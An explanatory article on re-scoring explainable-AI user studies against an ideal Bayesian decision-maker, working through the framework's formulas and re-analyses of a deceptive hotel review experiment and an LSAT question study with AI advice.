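# AI explanation user studies re-scored against an ideal Bayesian decision-maker

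## How a user study is scored against an ideal decision-maker

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. For example, when a lender's model rejects an application, the applicant might receive the main reasons, and when a model flags a chest X-ray, the radiologist might see part of the image highlighted. Much of this work is based on the hope that people who can see the reasons for advice will be better at deciding when to take it. Researchers test this in user studies by having people make decisions with and without the explanation and counting how many decisions are correct.

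The results have often been disappointing and hard to interpret. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by one percentage point. Participants may have overlooked most of the useful information in it, or there may have been only one point to gain. Since 2024, a small group of researchers, most of them at Northwestern University, has reanalyzed published data from several such experiments to find out which. They compare the participants with an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, an imaginary participant that sees what the people saw and knows exactly how often each thing they saw goes with each true answer. It uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Its score is the best anyone could have expected to achieve in that experiment, so comparing people's scores with it shows how much of the available payoff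 they collected.

### A typical experiment

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical study that resembles many real ones. Two hundred people each read 20 profiles of criminal defendants and predict whether each defendant will be re-arrested. They first make their predictions alone, then go through the same profiles again with a model's prediction and an explanation of it on the screen. They earn 50 cents for every correct final prediction. Half of the participants see one kind of explanation and half see another. Re-scoring requires only the resulting 4,000 rows of data, each of which records the profile, the true outcome, the person's first prediction, the model's prediction, the explanation and the person's final prediction.

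The explanations come in a few standard forms. For text, a common form is a highlight or heatmap that colours the words that weighed most in the model's prediction. Other studies show similar examples, often one past case with the same label as the prediction and one with the opposite label. For data in columns, such as a defendant's record, the explanation may be a list of feature weights, with one number per feature showing how far it pushed the prediction up or down. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for computing these weights, which can also set the colours of a heatmap. Some experiments include a heatmap that highlights words at random, as a kind of placebo.

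### Why accuracy alone is hard to read

The obvious way to report such an experiment is to compare the groups' average accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers; many experiments had several conditions and so contributed more than one effect size. On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without it, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. The average experiment therefore did not show complementary performance, in which a human with AI help outscores both. Whether participants saw an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention.

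*AutoAnalysis*, a later paper by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to search and code the literature on generative AI, yielding 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern held, with a gain of 0.53 over humans alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of humans alone and AI alone, though only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over humans alone (p = 0.002). The team rightly calls this analysis exploratory, because studies that offer explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

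Neither average shows why explanations do or don't help, because the experiments behind it differ in how much there was to gain. The 2024 meta-analysis discusses one experiment that used the same design on several tasks, with the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. On bird photographs, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Working with the AI improved people's accuracy more on the hotel reviews, by 14 points compared with 9. But participants in the hotel task would have done better to copy the AI every time, while those in the bird task beat it by 17 points. Neither result shows what was attainable. The accuracy figures are consistent with a perfect user of the same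 advice reaching 74 percent on the hotel reviews, or 95 percent.

### Origins in research on charts

The method of scoring a user study against an ideal decision-maker started in data visualization, where researchers run similar experiments to find out which charts help people decide. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) applied it to two award-winning studies. In one of them, people used displays of predicted bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. The original paper reported that with one of the displays, half of all decisions earned more than 95 percent of the optimal payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who never looked at a display and always left at the same well-chosen time would earn between 90 and 96 percent of the optimum, depending on the scenario, so even a good display could add very little.

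Jessica Hullman writes in a blog post about the work, *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments*, that she was an author of both re-examined studies and that they were the first two the team tried.

### The decision problem, the ceiling and the baseline

The first step in getting numbers like these is to write the experiment down as a decision problem. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) list the parts of one in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, using the example of someone booking a flight with help from a model. The state of the world, *s*, is whether the flight will be late, which the person does not know. The possible actions, *a*, are booking and not booking. A payoff function *u*(*a*, *s*), also called a scoring rule, assigns a number to each pair of action and state. A signal, *v*, is any information the person sees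 before deciding, such as the airline, the departure time, the model's prediction or an explanation. A joint distribution specifies how often each state occurs together with each signal.

The ideal decision-maker sees a signal, works out how probable each state is given that signal, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Averaging over all the signals that might turn up gives the rational benchmark, or ceiling:

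R(V) = E[ max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) | V = *v* ] ]

The inner part is the expected payoff of one action, given what the signal reveals. The "max" picks the best action for that signal, and the outer E averages over signals. The ceiling is usually well below a perfect score, because some uncertainty remains even when the information is used as well as possible. This scoring also doesn't reward or penalize participants for luck. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a participant sees a forecast and takes an umbrella, but no rain falls. If taking the umbrella was the best choice given the forecast, it would be wrong to mark it as an error.

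The rational baseline is the best expected payoff without looking at individual cases. In its simplest form the decision-maker knows only how common each state is, and so takes one fixed action throughout:

R(∅) = max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

The difference Δ = R(V) − R(∅) is the value of information, the most anyone could expect to gain from looking at V.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone must decide each evening whether to salt a parking lot. Leaving it unsalted on a freezing night loses 100 points, salting it on a mild night loses 10, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. The forecast always gives an expected low of 5 °C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of frost is 0.62, 4.78, 10.56 or 15.87 percent, each equally often. The average chance is 7.96 percent. A person who ignores the forecast does best never to salt, and loses an average of 7.96 points a night.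 A person who uses the forecast ideally salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses an average of 5.69. The difference, 2.27 points, is the value of information. A chart that showed only the expected temperature would have no value, because that temperature never changes. If the experimenters paid participants a dollar a trial, plus or minus a cent per point, using the forecast perfectly would earn only about 2.3 cents more per trial, which gives participants little incentive to try.

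When participants report a probability instead of choosing an action, the experimenter needs a proper scoring rule, a payoff under which stating one's true belief earns the most on average. The Brier score is one such rule. It penalizes the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the penalty were the plain distance instead, a person who believed rain had a 70 percent chance would do best by reporting 100 percent.

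People's scores can also understate what they know. A participant who got every yes/no question wrong would score zero, but anyone aware of the pattern could reverse the answers and score full marks. So Wu and colleagues also compute the information in decisions, which is the payoff an ideal decision-maker could earn by seeing only people's answers. The gap between the ceiling and this payoff is information that never made it into the answers, and the gap between this payoff and the actual score is information that people had but did not turn into good choices. With two states and yes/no answers, the measure reveals little, because once someone beats the prior-only baseline, reinterpreting their answers cannot improve their score. It can reveal more when people answer with probabilities. In the other visualization study, on whether to hire a player for a fantasy sports team, participants'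 probability estimates scored far better after being reinterpreted this way, because they had read a good deal from the charts but had trouble expressing it.

### The 2024 version: choosing between two answers

Guo and colleagues applied the method to AI advice in 2024 to study reliance. Appropriate reliance usually means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They object that this definition does not separate two skills, knowing how good the AI is in general and telling which of its answers to trust. The definition can also contradict itself. When people with AI help score below the AI alone, it seems they should have deferred to it more. But in the same data, most of the loss often comes from accepting wrong advice, which is deferring too much under the definition.

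The ideal decision-maker sees the case's features, the human's first unaided answer and the AI's answer, and must pick one of the two answers. The baseline is the score from always using the human's unaided answer or always using the AI's, whichever is higher. Anyone who beats this baseline has achieved complementary performance.

They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. (Where the human and the AI agree, there is nothing to choose.) They then add a handicapped ideal decision-maker, who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participant did, but may choose on which cases. Call its score R<sub>m</sub>, and call the participant's own score B. The participant's shortfall from the ceiling R splits into two parts, each a share of the value of information Δ:

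- reliance loss = (R − R<sub>m</sub>) / Δ, the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely;
- discrimination loss = (R<sub>m</sub> − B) / Δ, the payoff lost by following it on the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a study has 100 yes/no cases, and each correct answer earns one point. The human and the AI agree on 60 cases and are right on 48 of them. They disagree on the other 40, which fall into two sets of 20 that a careful observer could tell apart. The AI is right on 90 percent of the first set and 30 percent of the second. In these 40 cases, the human is right whenever the AI is wrong, because there are only two possible answers. The participant doesn't distinguish the two sets and follows the AI on 15 cases in each.

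| Cases | AI alone | Human alone | Ideal decision-maker | Participant | Ideal decision-maker held to the participant's reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 agreements | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 20 disagreements, AI strong | 18 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| 20 disagreements, AI weak | 6 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Total correct | 72 | 64 | 80 | 70 | 76 |

The baseline is 72, the AI's score, and the ceiling is 80, so the value of information is 8 points. The participant scored 70 and followed the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker follows it in 20. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow the AI in 30, it would take the AI's answer on all 20 strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, and score 76. Reliance loss is therefore (80 − 76) / 8 = 0.5, and discrimination loss is (76 − 70) / 8 = 0.75, for a total of 1.25. A total above 1 means that the participant lost more than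 the whole value of information and scored below the baseline, in this case two points lower than if they had copied the AI every time.

This participant's plain accuracy rose modestly, from 64 to 70. The participant trusts the AI too much, but lowering reliance to the ideal 50 percent would reduce accuracy if they still could not tell the two sets apart. Suppose a warning label had this effect. The participant would follow the AI on 10 of the 20 cases in each set and get 10 right per set, and their total would fall to 68. Reliance loss would vanish, but discrimination loss would double to 1.5. This participant needs help recognizing the weak cases, which an explanation might be expected to provide.

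### Why an explanation is worth nothing to the ideal decision-maker

Oddly, the ideal decision-maker has no use for explanations of the usual kind. Guo and colleagues mention this in a footnote. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which they revised in 2026, prove it. Write *x* for the features of the case, *ŷ* for the AI's prediction and *z* for the explanation. A heatmap or a list of feature weights is the output of a program that took *x* and *ŷ* as its input, so *z* = *g*(*x*, *ŷ*) for some fixed procedure *g*. Then:

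1. The ideal decision-maker knows the procedure. Given *x* and *ŷ*, it can work out *z* before anyone shows it.
2. Seeing *z* therefore changes none of its probabilities: p(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = p(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*) for every state.
3. With the same probabilities it takes the same best action, case by case.
4. The same actions earn the same average payoff, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ), and the explanation adds exactly zero.

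The argument does not depend on the payoff function, so the result holds for every decision problem. Hullman and colleagues derive it from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the state of the world, the produced signal cannot be worth more than the original. A signal produced this way is called a garbling. This holds even if the process involves chance, so a random heatmap is also a garbling. The AI's prediction is one too if the model used only features that the decision-maker can also see, and an ideal decision-maker who sees the full case would then not need the AI.

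The proof does not cover information from outside the case. A fact about the patient that appeared in the explanation but in neither the features nor the prediction would be a new signal, and could have value even for the ideal decision-maker.

An explanation could help real people because they cannot compute it in their heads and don't know the joint distribution. Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker who could benefit. The first perceives the features imprecisely. For example, a person skimming a long review may miss a telling phrase that a highlight would point out. The second has sound beliefs but chooses erratically, perhaps for lack of time. This person can check whether they would have relied on the features that drove the prediction, and weight the advice accordingly. Both need some prior idea of how features relate to the truth. Someone without one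 would have nothing to compare the highlighted words with, and could learn only from an explanation that directly stated how likely the prediction was to be correct.

Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, describes this as information that the explanation "unlocks". The information was already in the case, and one can calculate without an experiment how much of it there is to unlock.

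### The 2025 version, and what an explanation can be worth

For that calculation, Hullman and colleagues needed a different ideal decision-maker from the one in the 2024 analysis. Theirs uses the features of the case and may give any answer, including one that contradicts both the human's and the AI's. The baseline also changes, to the prior-only R(∅), which is the payoff from knowing only how common each state is. If people's answers contain information that the recorded features lack, the ceiling has to be calculated from those answers too.

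The participant in the table scored 70, which is a failure against the 2024 baseline of 72. If half of the 100 cases have the answer yes, the prior-only baseline is 50, and the same score is a gain of 20 points. That would be two thirds of the value of information if the ceiling stayed at 80. The ceiling could well be higher, because the features might reveal the error in some of the 12 cases where the human and the AI agreed on the wrong answer. A decision-maker who can only choose between their answers can never correct those cases. However, a ceiling estimated from features can overfit, since no two texts or images are quite alike.

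Hullman and colleagues divide the value of information in the features into two parts. The independent value of an explanation, R(Z) − R(∅), is the payoff an ideal decision-maker gains from the information about the truth in the explanation alone. Researchers can find it by hiding the case and showing only the heatmap. The contextual value, R(X) − R(Z), is the further payoff available only by using the case's own features. It limits how much more a person could gain if the explanation helped them read the case properly. An explanation can have positive independent value despite the zero-value proof, because the proof concerns a decision-maker who already has the features.

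People usually know something about a case already, and an explanation that only repeats what they know won't improve their decisions. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore measure human-complementary information, the decision-relevant information in a signal that people's unaided decisions do not already reflect. If A stands for those decisions, the human-complementary information in a signal V is R(A, V) − R(A), the score an ideal decision-maker could get from the decisions and the signal together minus the score it could get from the decisions alone. The formula assumes that any information people use shows up in how their decisions vary. The result may be low because the signal has little to do with the truth or because people have already used the information in it.

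An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose guessing from the prior gets 50 percent of reviews right, an ideal reader of the heatmap alone gets 70 percent, and an ideal reader of the full text gets 90 percent. The explanation then has an independent value and a contextual value of 20 points each. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker given only people's unaided answers gets 80 percent right, and still gets 80 percent when given the heatmap too. The heatmap then has no human-complementary information, despite its independent value, because people had already noticed the words it highlights. The full text would add 10 points, and a better explanation might help people use the information they missed.

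The revised version of *Explanations are a Means to an End* reports a similar medical case. The researchers took a public collection of chest X-rays, used blood tests to determine which patients had a heart problem, and inferred the doctors' decisions about further testing from their written reports. An ideal decision-maker with the images could have scored about 0.12 higher than one with only the inferred decisions, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. The explanations they tried (feature weights from LIME and SHAP, and similar examples) provided little of that improvement on their own.

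Measuring the behavioral value of an explanation, unlike these quantities, requires showing the explanation to people. It is the change in participants' payoff when they are given the explanation (B with it minus B without it), which is what user studies have always reported. It can be negative if the explanation leads people to worse decisions. It can also exceed the total value of information if people without the explanation do worse than they would by giving the same answer every time. Hullman and colleagues regard that as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants how common each state was might have helped them as much. Hullman recommends doing the calculations first, and recruiting participants to test the explanation only if the case contains useful information that people's unaided answers don't reflect.

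## Spotting deceptive hotel reviews

Researchers have applied both versions of the method to the same experiment, in which people try to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, and the results seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues concluded that there was hardly any room to do better than the AI, but Hullman and colleagues found that the reviews and explanations held a great deal of useful information that people lacked. Another puzzle, from the experiment itself, is that highlighting words at random helped people nearly as much as highlighting the words that mattered to the model.

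### The original experiment

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used an existing collection of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half are genuine TripAdvisor reviews, and half are fakes written on request by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Earlier research had found that people do no better than chance at telling them apart, while a computer can pick up patterns that people miss, such as the fakes' tendency to be vaguer about how a place is laid out. Lai and Tan trained a simple model on 80 percent of the reviews. It adds up a fixed weight for each word in a review. It classified 87 percent of the remaining 320 reviews correctly, which makes it much stronger than the AI in the hotel-review experiment mentioned earlier.

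The participants were also Mechanical Turk workers. After three practice reviews with the answers given, each person judged 20 of the 320 test reviews. They earned a dollar plus two cents for every correct answer, so someone who always copied the AI could expect to earn about 15 cents more than someone who guessed. Lai and Tan put 80 people in each of nine groups, so every review got five answers per group.

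The control group saw only the review. Three groups also saw an explanation but not the AI's prediction: the model's ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in one colour, a heatmap of those words, or the two most similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive. The other five groups saw the prediction, and four of them also saw one more thing: the two similar reviews, the heatmap, a heatmap of randomly chosen words, or a statement that the machine was about 87 percent accurate. The heatmaps used darker shades for heavier words but did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have revealed the prediction.

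| What participants saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and stated accuracy | 74.6% |
| (AI alone) | 87% |

Among the explanations shown without the prediction, highlights and heatmaps raised accuracy slightly but significantly over the control group, and similar reviews made no significant difference. One participant described looking for the words "my" and "I" because the deceptive practice review had been full of them. Lai and Tan suspected that the highlights might not have helped at all without the practice reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) later used the same task to test tutorials that teach people such patterns before they start.

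Lai and Tan concluded that showing the prediction makes the largest difference, and that adding an explanation works about as well as stating that the AI is very accurate. They preferred the explanation because it pushes people less openly towards the AI's answer and so leaves them more say in the decision. They also measured trust, which they defined as the share of all reviews on which a person gave the same answer as the AI. In all five arms with a prediction, people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Lai and Tan inferred from this that people can "somewhat" tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but the difference was significant in only two arms, the one with the stated accuracy and the one with the random heatmap.

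### Little room above the AI

Guo and colleagues re-scored the five arms in which participants saw the AI's prediction. Their baseline is the better of the human alone and the AI alone, in this case the AI with 87 percent accuracy. The best arm scored 12 percentage points below that baseline.

They also found that the ceiling was only marginally higher than the baseline. The accuracy figures show roughly why. Suppose an unaided person has a 51 percent chance of being right on any review, whether or not the AI gets it right. Then 100 reviews divide up as follows:

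| | Unaided person right | Unaided person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 44 | 43 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 6 |

The ideal decision-maker must choose either the AI's answer or the person's, so it can improve on the AI's score of 87 only by switching to the person's answer in the 7 cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. Even with perfect hindsight it could score at most 94, and in practice it would have trouble finding those 7 cases. If it saw only the two answers, it would never switch, because the AI is right in 43 of the 50 disagreements. Guo and colleagues therefore let it read the review too, explaining that two yes/no answers alone carry too little information to set a meaningful upper limit.

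The main estimate of the ceiling is generous because it treats the collected data as the whole truth, so the ideal decision-maker in effect remembers how each review turned out. Even so, the ceiling was only slightly above the AI's score. A stricter estimate, which groups similar reviews to prevent this memorizing, led to the same conclusions.

Participants also followed the AI too rarely to match its accuracy, no matter how well they chose when to follow it. In the heatmap arm, they gave the AI's answer on 78.7 percent of reviews. If that includes all 50 reviews where they would have given that answer anyway, they followed the AI in about 29 of the 50 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI in only 29 disagreements could get at most 44 + 29 + 7 = 80 reviews right, which is worse than copying the AI every time. Using their own estimates, Guo and colleagues also found that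 the AI alone outscored an ideal decision-maker held to the participants' level of reliance in every arm with an explanation.

One weakness of these estimates is that each participant was in only one arm, so nobody who saw a prediction had first judged the same review alone. Guo and colleagues had to model the missing first answers from how people tended to answer each review. The split between reliance loss and discrimination loss therefore depends on these modeled answers.

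The losses are also very large because they are expressed as shares of a small value of information. By the rough figures above, that value is at most 7 points, and the heatmap arm scored about 21 points below a ceiling of 94, a loss of three times the value. If the ceiling were 91, the loss would be more than four and a half times the value. The comparison between arms is more reliable than the size of any one loss.

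Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance, because the AI was consistently better than the people. They are right, so the study is not evidence that explanations cannot produce complementary performance. But Lai and Tan wanted to know how much an AI could improve people's accuracy in decisions that people ought to keep making for legal or ethical reasons. They also acknowledged that the machine was far ahead of humans on this task.

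### Stated accuracy or a heatmap

In their 2024 analysis, Guo and colleagues also compared the two most successful additions to the prediction, a statement of the AI's accuracy and a heatmap. The two led to about the same reliance loss, but the accuracy statement led to less discrimination loss. This fits the original results. People in the two arms followed the AI about equally often, but those who saw the accuracy figure got 74.6 percent right, compared with 72.5 percent for those who saw the heatmap. The accuracy group must therefore have followed the AI more often when it was right.

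They presume this is because an accuracy figure gives people information about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. A heatmap shows which words influenced the model, but not how often it is right. There are several reasons to doubt this presumption.

The same sentence about accuracy appeared with every review, so it could not by itself show anyone which predictions to reject. It could still have helped indirectly, because someone who knows that the AI is right 87 percent of the time may overrule it only when very sure, and so choose better cases in which to overrule it. Hullman and colleagues similarly note in their later paper that a fixed accuracy summary can be useful if it helps people make better use of what they already know.

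However, another part of the original experiment suggests that participants paid little attention to the stated accuracy. Lai and Tan told other groups that the machine was 70, 60 or 50 percent accurate, while showing them the same predictions. People followed the AI a little less as the stated figure fell, but even those who read "50 percent" followed it more, and scored significantly higher, than people who saw the predictions with no accuracy figure. On a yes/no question with equally common answers, a machine that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so anyone who had understood the figure as information about the AI would have ignored its predictions. When Lai and Tan added that 50 percent means "correct 5 out of 10 times", people's accuracy and their willingness to follow the AI both fell to about the level of the group with no figure.

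People who saw the true accuracy figure also finished faster than any other group, averaging 8.3 minutes, compared with 14.4 for those who saw similar reviews without a prediction. They don't seem to have examined the reviews with special care. The difference to be explained is only two points. Each group produced 1,600 answers, so if these were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points. The lower discrimination loss may be real, but this experiment is weak evidence for it and even weaker evidence for the reason behind it.

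### Much more room above guessing

Hullman and colleagues used the prior-only baseline, which is 50 percent here because half of the reviews are deceptive. They let the ideal decision-maker answer either "deceptive" or "genuine". They re-scored the explanations that used similar reviews, heatmaps and random heatmaps.

The published dataset doesn't include the explanations participants saw, so Hullman and colleagues had to regenerate them from the original instructions. For the similar reviews, they chose the two closest matches in wording, one with the same predicted answer and one with the opposite. For the heatmaps, their appendix describes taking the ten words with the largest weights in the model, although the main text describes using LIME. For the random heatmaps, they drew ten new words from each review. The similar reviews and real heatmaps are probably close to the originals, since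 the instructions leave few choices, but the new random heatmaps cannot be the ones participants saw. Any differences from the originals affect the calculated value of each explanation, but not the behavioral values, which depend only on how participants answered.

Similar reviews and heatmaps each had an independent value of about 40 to 50 percent of the total value of information. Hullman and colleagues do not state the total in their text, but they report that people's decisions without the explanations contained information worth about 0.1 above the baseline, or about 20 percent of the total. That puts the total around 0.5 and the ceiling near 100 percent correct. Both reported figures are heavily rounded, but the ceiling must be at least 87 percent, because an ideal decision-maker who reads the review can always work out the AI's prediction. The total must therefore be between 0.37 and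 0.5, so an ideal decision-maker who saw only the heatmap or only the similar reviews would get between 65 and 75 percent right.

Some of that information was already in people's decisions. The explanations alone supplied between 0.26 and 0.39 of the value those decisions lacked, or 10 to 16 percentage points if the total is near 0.5. The rest was available only to someone who read the review itself well, and Hullman and colleagues consider this the larger part of an explanation's potential value.

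The figure of 0.2 for people's own decisions looks too high if it refers to people who worked entirely alone. The control group was right 51.1 percent of the time. With yes/no answers, an ideal decision-maker who saw one such person's answer could do no better than that, which is a gain of one point over the baseline rather than the ten that 0.2 represents. People who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation were right 61.9 percent of the time, a gain of twelve points. The decisions may therefore come from this second group, and Hullman and colleagues do measure the possible improvement against performance with only the AI's prediction. Pooling the five control answers to each review might also raise the figure. If the decisions do come from the second group, most of the 0.2 came from the AI and almost none from people's own reading of the reviews.

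The behavioral values were all positive. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), similar reviews by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11), and random heatmaps by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

In Hullman and colleagues' definition, both groups see the AI's prediction and only one sees the explanation, so these gains don't include the much larger effect of the prediction itself. The original accuracy figures are consistent with this. The heatmap arm scored 10.6 points higher than the arm with the prediction alone, and the arm with similar reviews scored 7.8 points higher. Compared with the control group, which saw no prediction, the differences would have been 21.4 and 18.6 points.

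Hullman and colleagues find these gains unsurprising because people were so poor at spotting deception without explanations. They contrast this with judging the sentiment of product reviews, where explanations offered little that people's decisions did not already reflect and barely improved those decisions.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The choice of baseline accounts for most of the disagreement. The table uses the rough division of 100 reviews above and the highest ceiling each set of rules allows.

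| | 2024 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87 (copy the AI) | 50 (always give the same answer) |
| Permitted answers | The person's or the AI's | Any |
| Highest possible ceiling | 94 | 100 |
| Most that information could add | 7 points | 50 points |
| Heatmap arm, at 72.5 | 14.5 below the baseline | 22.5 above the baseline |

The maximum gain from information differs by 43 points. Lowering the baseline from 87 to 50 accounts for 37 of those points. The other 6 come from which answers are permitted, and correspond to the reviews that both the person and the AI got wrong.

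The two analyses therefore don't contradict each other, but it is easy to read too much into the second. Of the 50 points of possible improvement it finds, a participant could have collected 37 by copying the AI's prediction and ignoring the explanation. A heatmap seen alone is worth 15 to 25 points to an ideal decision-maker, less than the prediction displayed on the same screen. Much of that value may come from information already in the prediction, since both come from the same word weights. The heatmap's independent value does not measure how much more someone could learn from it after seeing the prediction.

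The right baseline depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. An organization that could let the AI decide alone should compare people with the AI's 87 percent, and every arm failed by that standard. If a person has to make the decision, as Lai and Tan assumed, the prior-only baseline is more useful because it shows how much there is to learn from a review. For a designer choosing whether to add a heatmap to a prediction people already see, the behavioral value of 0.10 is the most direct evidence.

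### Why random highlighting helped

Even that figure should be read with caution, because a heatmap of random words achieved 0.07. The random words contained no information about how the model reached its prediction. They could have drawn attention to a useful word by luck, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gain. People who saw the real heatmap without the prediction did only slightly better than the control group, so highlighting the right words was not enough to make people good at the task.

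A simpler explanation is that any kind of highlighting made people more willing to follow the AI. Lai and Tan included the random heatmap to test for this, and it significantly increased how often people followed the prediction. In this task, following the AI more often raises accuracy even if people can't tell when it is right. If someone follows the AI on a random selection of reviews and gives the opposite answer on the others, each additional review on which they follow it has an 87 percent chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one and a 13 percent chance of doing the reverse. Following it on ten more reviews adds 7.4 correct answers on average.

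The increase in how often people followed the AI is enough to account for most of the gain in accuracy. Someone who chose at random when to follow the AI would need to follow it on 66 percent of reviews to match the 61.9 percent accuracy of the group that saw only the prediction. With the random heatmap, people followed it on 73.4 percent of reviews, which would raise accuracy by about 5.4 points, compared with a measured gain of about 7. With the real heatmap, they followed it on 78.7 percent, which would raise accuracy by 9.3 points, compared with a measured gain of 10.6. If the group that saw only the prediction had some ability to tell when the AI was right, it must have followed the AI on fewer than 66 percent of reviews to reach its score, and the increase in following would explain even more of the gain.

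Lai and Tan took the highly significant difference between 78.7 and 73.4 percent as evidence that the effect was more than a placebo and that people can interpret valuable information in the model's word weights. But these percentages measure how often people followed the AI, and people may follow advice more readily when the highlighted words look relevant, whether or not the advice is good. If people had understood the highlights, they should have become better at rejecting wrong predictions.

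There is no sign that the real heatmap helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Because the answers were yes/no, we can calculate how often people followed each kind of prediction from their accuracy and how often they followed the AI overall. With the real heatmap, people followed about 79 percent of the correct predictions and 74 percent of the wrong ones. With the random heatmap, their accuracy was about 69 percent, judging from the arm's behavioral value, which means they followed roughly 74 percent of the correct predictions and 67 percent of the wrong ones. The real heatmap seems to have made people accept more predictions of both kinds. This agrees with Lai and Tan's tests, which found a significant difference between correct and wrong predictions with the random heatmap but not with the real one.

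The false accuracy statements had a similar effect. One that should have made people ignore the AI raised their accuracy, apparently because any remark about the AI made its answer more persuasive. The original study's main conclusion therefore holds under both re-scorings. People who saw a prediction with an explanation decided better than people who saw only the prediction. The re-scorings don't show that they did so by using the information in the explanation. Hullman and colleagues calculate that this information could have added 10 points or more. Participants gained 8 to 10, but they may not have used most of the information, because the random heatmap added 7 points while containing none of the model's reasoning.

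An experiment can separate persuasion from understanding more easily when the AI is about as accurate as the people it advises, because people would not become more accurate by following it more often without knowing when it is right.

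## Law-school admission questions answered with AI advice

In the hotel-review experiment, people could score higher just by agreeing with the AI more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, set out to remove that shortcut. They had noticed that in many studies where explanations raised people's accuracy, the AI alone would have done even better, and they listed eight examples, including Lai and Tan's. In one, on guessing people's income bracket, the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time, people alone 65 percent, and the two together 73 percent.

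Bansal and colleagues chose test questions on which the AI would be about as accurate as an average participant, because people have few mistakes to catch when the AI is much more accurate than they are. They ran three tasks with 1,626 people in all. In two, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The third, which Guo and colleagues later re-scored, used questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an entrance exam for American law schools.

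### The experiment

The LSAT questions test reasoning, such as spotting where two arguments conflict, and need no legal knowledge. Bansal and colleagues took 20 four-option questions from a preparation book. For the AI, they used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained it further on questions from standardized exams. It answered 13 of the 20 correctly (65 percent), while people in a pilot study averaged 67 percent.

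The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had first answered two screening questions correctly. They earned 30 cents for each right answer, 15 times the rate in the hotel study, plus bonuses for reaching 30, 50 and 85 percent. Copying the AI throughout would have missed the top bonus. There were about 100 people in each of five groups:

- one group worked alone;
- one saw the AI's answer and a percentage for its confidence;
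- one also saw a short argument for the AI's answer;
- one saw arguments for the AI's first and second choices;
- one saw the second argument only when the AI's confidence was low, which the researchers called an adaptive explanation and hoped would make people think harder about doubtful answers.

No program of the time could write usable arguments for these questions, so one of the researchers wrote them. For correct options, the researcher condensed the book's own explanation to at most two sentences. For every wrong option, they made up a supporting argument of similar tone and length. Bansal and colleagues intended these expert explanations as an upper bound on quality. The explanations were well written, but they were especially unhelpful for catching the AI's mistakes, because whenever the AI was wrong, participants saw a competent argument for the wrong answer.

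The proof that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker doesn't apply to these arguments, because their writer knew the correct answers. The wording could have hinted at those answers, although matching the tone of the arguments was a sensible precaution against this.

### The original result

All four groups with AI help achieved complementary performance, which is unusual in this literature. The group that saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 20.1 percent higher, in relative terms, than the group working alone. Bansal and colleagues plot the LSAT accuracies without printing the values. The assisted group must have beaten the AI's 65 percent, and the chart's scale ends at 75, so people working alone must have scored between about 54 and 62 percent. That is below the pilot's 67 percent, and it means the AI was more accurate than people working alone, by at most 11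 points, compared with 36 in the hotel study.

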